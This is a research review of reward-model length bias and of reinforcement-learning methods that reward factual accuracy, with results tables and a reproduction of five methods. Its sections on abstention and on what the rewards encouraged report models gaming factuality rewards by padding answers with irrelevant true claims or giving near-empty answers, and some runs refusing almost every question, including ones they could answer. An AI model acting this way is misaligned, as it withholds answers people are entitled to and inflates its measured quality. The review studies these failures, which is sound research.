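*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, or "heads", and trains their sum to predict which answer people preferred. Training also pushes one head to correlate with answer length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the assistant using only the other. This reduced the reward's correlation with length from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy at predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

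The ODIN paper also tested the trained assistants on TruthfulQA. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.7%, the one trained on an ordinary reward model 33.9%, and the one trained with ODIN 34.6%. The two trained models were compared at similar answer lengths. Their scores differ by less than one point, and the test was multiple choice, so the scores do not show whether the assistants' own long answers became more accurate.

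ODIN removes only a linear relationship between length and reward during training. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. They trained a small model to predict the reward from length alone, then retrained the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction while still matching human preferences.

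With Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they preferred the longer one. The assistants trained with it wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons. The other tests covered conversation and instruction following, and did not check facts.

Kim and colleagues tested whether retraining a reward model on the rewritten answers described earlier made it better at recognising accurate answers. On the factuality part of the RewardBench 2 test, the original model chose the right answer 36.4% of the time. Retraining raised this to 46.1%, while the team's own version of ODIN scored 30.1%. Removing a bias towards length can therefore make a reward model better or worse at judging facts, depending on the method. The retrained model became worse at mathematics, however, falling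 from 35.0% to 24.4%. The team judged the assistants trained with these reward models by win rate, so it is unknown whether the better reward model made them more accurate.

One possible reason for losses like these is that a longer answer is sometimes what the question calls for. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep both of ODIN's heads but let the prompt decide how much length should count:

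reward = quality score + (weight chosen for this prompt) × length score

On the WebGPT comparisons, this method predicted human preferences 63.2% of the time, against 62.2% for an ordinary reward model and 57.9% for ODIN. An assistant trained with it also won more comparisons than it lost against one trained on the ordinary reward model. The evaluation did not cover factual accuracy either, and preferences are a poor guide to it. If raters like long biographies of obscure people, the adaptive weight will reward length on the prompts where extra claims are least reliable.

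Users may also ask for a certain length, so *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* trains the reward model to distinguish people's preferences about content from explicit instructions about length.

### From mathematics to open-ended answers

Most of the evidence for gates, separate normalisation and accuracy floors comes from mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. The program rarely passes a false answer, so the first row of the earlier table is a reasonable guide there. The style reward in these experiments also nearly always concerned length, and most of the text it shortened was reasoning rather than explanation for a reader. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether their method works for open-ended writing.

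An open-ended answer may contain dozens of claims, so the developer has to decide how many must be true for the answer to pass the gate. Requiring all of them to be true is impractical with current checkers. The claims that Amatya and colleagues checked by hand suggest, very roughly, that VeriScore passes only a few per cent of false claims about people but rejects about 40% of true ones. If those errors were independent, an answer with ten true claims would pass the gate less than 1% of the time. The model would also learn to favour facts that are easy to find by searching.

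A lower threshold is more practical but gives the full style bonus to answers with some errors. At a threshold of 80% precision, the biography of Marie Curie from the first section would pass despite two false claims. At 90%, it would fail, while the cautious version with three claims would pass. A gate based on precision alone therefore encourages a model to say less, which is one reason to reward detail and relevance too.

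Gulhane and Indurthi use a rule to check answers that can be verified and a reward model to score the rest. This extends the method to open-ended questions, but there the gate is only as reliable as the reward model, which may itself give higher scores to polished falsehoods.

None of these experiments tested a gated reward for warmth, which is harder to gate because many conversations that call for it contain no factual claim to check. If the developer rewards warmth unconditionally in those conversations, a habit of agreeing could still spread to factual questions. Including conversations in which an upset user also states a false belief would give the gate a claim to check.

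## Training experiments that reward accuracy directly, and an attempt to reproduce them

Training a model to reason about mathematics can make it less accurate about facts. Chen and colleagues measured factual precision on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Several teams have therefore made a fact-checker's verdict the main reward, but a model can earn this reward by saying very little or by listing true facts that nobody asked for.

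### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of about 3,000 prompts, the model wrote ten answers and then learned to imitate the most precise one. They then applied a variant of GRPO to about 4,000 further prompts, using this reward:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

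F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, both counted by a faster version of VeriScore. Answers in the wrong format score −1. The table gives the sum of the first two terms for the answers about Marie Curie from the first section.

| Answer | Supported / total claims | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious version | 3 / 3 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
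| Original biography | 8 / 10 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.947 |
| Padded version | 12 / 20 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.828 |
| "I don't know" | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short, cautious answer scores slightly higher than the longer biography unless λ is large. The judge can also reverse this order. With λ at zero and μ at 0.1, the biography's score rises to 0.827 if the judge prefers it to the original model's answer, while the cautious answer's score stays at 0.750 if the judge does not prefer it to the original model's answer. Admitting ignorance earns nothing from the first two terms, whereas an answer with one true claim and nine false ones earns 0.09, so the reward encourages the model to attempt an answer.

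Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different terms in the reward. The figures below are averages over the six sets of prompts. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each version's responses with the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
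| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision alone improved both factual measures, but the answers did worse with the judge. The model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Such statements can raise the reward, as the reply about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes, described earlier, shows. A reply that makes one true claim about Wildes and 29 about immigration law has a precision term of 30/31, or 0.97.

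The "relevance" term rewards general appeal, and other evidence shows that such rewards often favour style over accuracy. Here it raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points, probably because it could add at most 0.1 to a reward that mostly depended on facts. An appeal reward did worse on its own in a separate project, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B on a language model's rating of overall quality. The share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

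They also trained the same model with VeriScore as the reward. Incorrect claims fell to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. This supports the finding that rewarding factual scores alone makes answers less appealing. Neither team had people check the claims in the trained models' answers, and Chen and colleagues used versions of VeriScore for both training and testing, so some of the measured gain may reflect quirks of the scorer.

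### Accuracy through saying less

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a long answer only if every claim in it was supported, with small deductions for poor formatting and thin content. The share of accurate claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Multiplying accuracy by the number of claims gives about 4.8 true claims per answer before training and 6.1 afterwards, so the shorter answers were also more informative.

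The researchers tested two models on biographies, broader factual prompts and questions about a supplied document. By the same calculation, the number of true claims fell in the other five combinations of model and task. On the broader prompts, for example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but its true claims fell from about 20 to 14 per answer.

Wang and colleagues then tried rewarding answers based on how many claims they contained compared with the original model's. Answers grew longer late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. Rewarding answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's did not increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept rating the shorter answers higher because the original model's answers contained so many errors.

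A checklist can specify which facts an answer should cover, while a reward that counts claims gives credit for any claim. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a checklist for each prompt by sampling eight answers from the original model, checking the claims against Wikipedia and keeping the important supported ones. Their reward included the share of the checklist that a new answer covered. They report a better balance of precision and recall than with FActScore-based rewards, which consistently raised precision but lowered recall. The checklist should also give little credit for facts about immigration law in a biography, though it cannot reward a relevant fact that none of the eight answers mentioned.

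### Paying a model to abstain

If a model does not know the answer to a short question, the best response is usually to say so. Suppose a correct answer earns a, abstaining earns r and a wrong answer costs w. Answering then has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds

(r + w)/(a + w)

Four published rewards set very different thresholds:

| Reward | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
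|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL (correctness term) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions using retrieved documents, and varied the reward for abstaining. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly.

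| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct answers by 1.1. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1. Which setting is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A model trained with abstentions scored the same as errors almost never abstained, answering 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly.

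Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, combined the rewards in the table with a format score and a score for supported facts in the model's reasoning. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a hard set of short factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. The whole improvement came from refusals, which rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The trained model would mislead fewer people, but it got about five questions right both before and after training. When Ren and colleagues scored a refusal the same as an error, refusals rose early in training and then fell as the model went back to guessing.

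The binary retrieval-augmented reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues gives one point unless a checker finds a contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents. Abstaining therefore always earns the same reward as a correct answer, but this need not make the model refuse everything. Ideal training would remove the wrong answers and keep the starting ratio of correct answers to abstentions. A model that starts out answering a question correctly 20% of the time and abstaining 1% of the time would end up correct about 95% of the time. If it starts at 1% correct and 4% abstaining, it would end up abstaining 80% of the time.

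The results broadly fit this account. On PopQA, another set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B learned to abstain 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, it was as accurate as before. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. In one comparison, however, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty's coefficient was 0.001. Tripling the coefficient prevented this.

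### When refusal spreads too far

A penalty for errors can also teach a model to refuse questions it could answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that correctly solved 70.1% of the school mathematics problems it answered. A correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and an error lost λ points. Refusing every problem therefore earns more on average than answering every problem when λ is above 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

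With a penalty a quarter of that size, the trained models abstained on 1% and 3% of problems in two runs. With four times the break-even penalty, the models in both runs abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. At that penalty, a selective model would still answer any problem it had more than a 90% chance of solving. Abstaining is another habit that spread from some prompts to others.

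Supervised training can have the same effect. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it never answered correctly in repeated attempts. After this training on factual questions, their Llama model refused 91.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the TruthRL reward refused 2.7% and scored 84.6%.

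Models trained to refuse may also fail to do so when the prompt changes. Wang and colleagues included an instruction to admit ignorance in half of their training prompts. When they removed it at test time, the model stopped recognising unanswerable questions altogether. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers would still need to test whether the model refuses too many questions it used to answer correctly.

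### Reproducing five methods

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods: FLAME, KnowRL, the method of Chen and colleagues, FactAlign and FAITH. FactAlign labels whole answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable, and FAITH adds an estimate of whether the model knows the answer to each prompt. The team first followed each paper's set-up as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of the five methods.

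To reproduce FLAME, Amatya and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models, as in the original study. FLAME's factual precision on biographies was 54.2%, compared with 51.6% after standard training, a gain of 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. Its win rate against standard training was 37.7%, well below the published 51.2%, so the gain in accuracy came with a loss of helpfulness that the original study had not found. Because the original team had not released its reward models, Amatya and colleagues had to use different ones. They also had to use a newer judge, so they could not isolate the reason their results differed.

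KnowRL was sensitive to its settings. Four runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of training questions. These runs either skipped the initial supervised stage or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper. In a run that followed the paper on both points, the model refused only 0.2%. The KnowRL team's released model is the one mentioned earlier whose score rose while it declined 93% of questions.

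FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point, as the paper reported, but a retrained version did worse than the starting point. The retraining left out general-purpose data, and the original paper had also found a small decline without such data.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same tests for each. The last two columns count only claims that a language model judged relevant to the prompt.

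| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.6% | 27.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| Chen and colleagues | 23.1% | 25.4 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.2% | 0.036 |

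Only two improvements over the original model were statistically significant on any test. One was in FAITH's precision, and was an artefact of answers so short that they contained less than one claim on average. The other was a 0.017 gain in F1 for Chen and colleagues' method, but this gain was no longer significant when the recall target K increased from 20 to 23.

### What the rewards encouraged

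FAITH trains on questions with very short reference answers. After the supervised stage, the model's average biography fell from 274 words to three, and it stayed that short during reinforcement learning. FAITH's reward model also learned from labels that mark an answer correct if the reference contains it, so a fragment of the reference can count as correct. KnowRL's reward was also designed for short questions. Without a reference answer, it gave little guidance on long answers, which became longer and less precise.

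Chen and colleagues' reward gave credit for irrelevant facts. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained by Amatya and colleagues responded that it had no information, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. That answer scored 0.93 for precision and nothing for relevance. Amatya and colleagues had accidentally left the relevance term out of this training run, but the term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, and a second run that included it gave similar results.

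Whether training caused this behaviour is less clear. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, at the bottom of the range for models that wrote long answers. After training, such claims fell slightly in biographies, from 1.4 to 1.1 per biography, but rose from 4.0 to 4.4 per answer on broader factual prompts. The reward does not discourage irrelevant facts, but these small changes are weak evidence that it led the model to add them.

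The large losses on TruthfulQA also came before reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage alone, accuracy was 23.6% with the method of Chen and colleagues and 16.5% with FAITH. Reinforcement learning changed each figure by half a point. The second stage barely changed any method's scores, so scores on the common tests reflect the supervised stages more than the rewards.

### How strong is the null result?

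The shared comparison ran each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model. The second stage of each method trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the rest of the model fixed. Larger models or full fine-tuning might show larger benefits. These limitations do not explain FLAME's low win rate, which came from full fine-tuning at the published size.

The most serious objection is that Amatya and colleagues trained Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps instead of about 3,700. When they reproduced the method's original set-up, biography precision rose by 1.1 points, compared with a published gain of 21.2. Random variation between runs could hide a gain of a few points but is unlikely to hide one of 21. The shorter training and the adapter are more plausible explanations for the smaller gain, and Amatya and colleagues accept that their run covers only about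 a tenth of the published training.

Shorter reinforcement learning cannot fully explain why the two teams' results differed, because they already differed after the supervised stage that came before it. Chen and colleagues reported that the supervised stage alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same released examples for this stage, but precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The two teams asked about different sets of people and may have differed in other ways.

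Results from another team suggest that the gains are real for some models. *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with a VeriScore reward and with the binary reward, as comparisons for its own method. The table shows average F1, out of 100, on five sets of factual prompts.

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
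| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |

The gain on Llama-3.1-8B is some evidence that accuracy rewards can work at this size. The flat F1 results for Qwen3-8B could still be consistent with the large drop in errors that Chen, Asai and colleagues found in the same model, because F1 also falls when an answer contains fewer true claims.

Chen and colleagues have released their training code and data, so another team could repeat the full training with several seeds and score only relevant claims. The hardware needed is an obstacle. The original reinforcement learning used 40 H100 chips, not counting those that ran the fact-checker, while the first reproduction used one H100 and one older A100.
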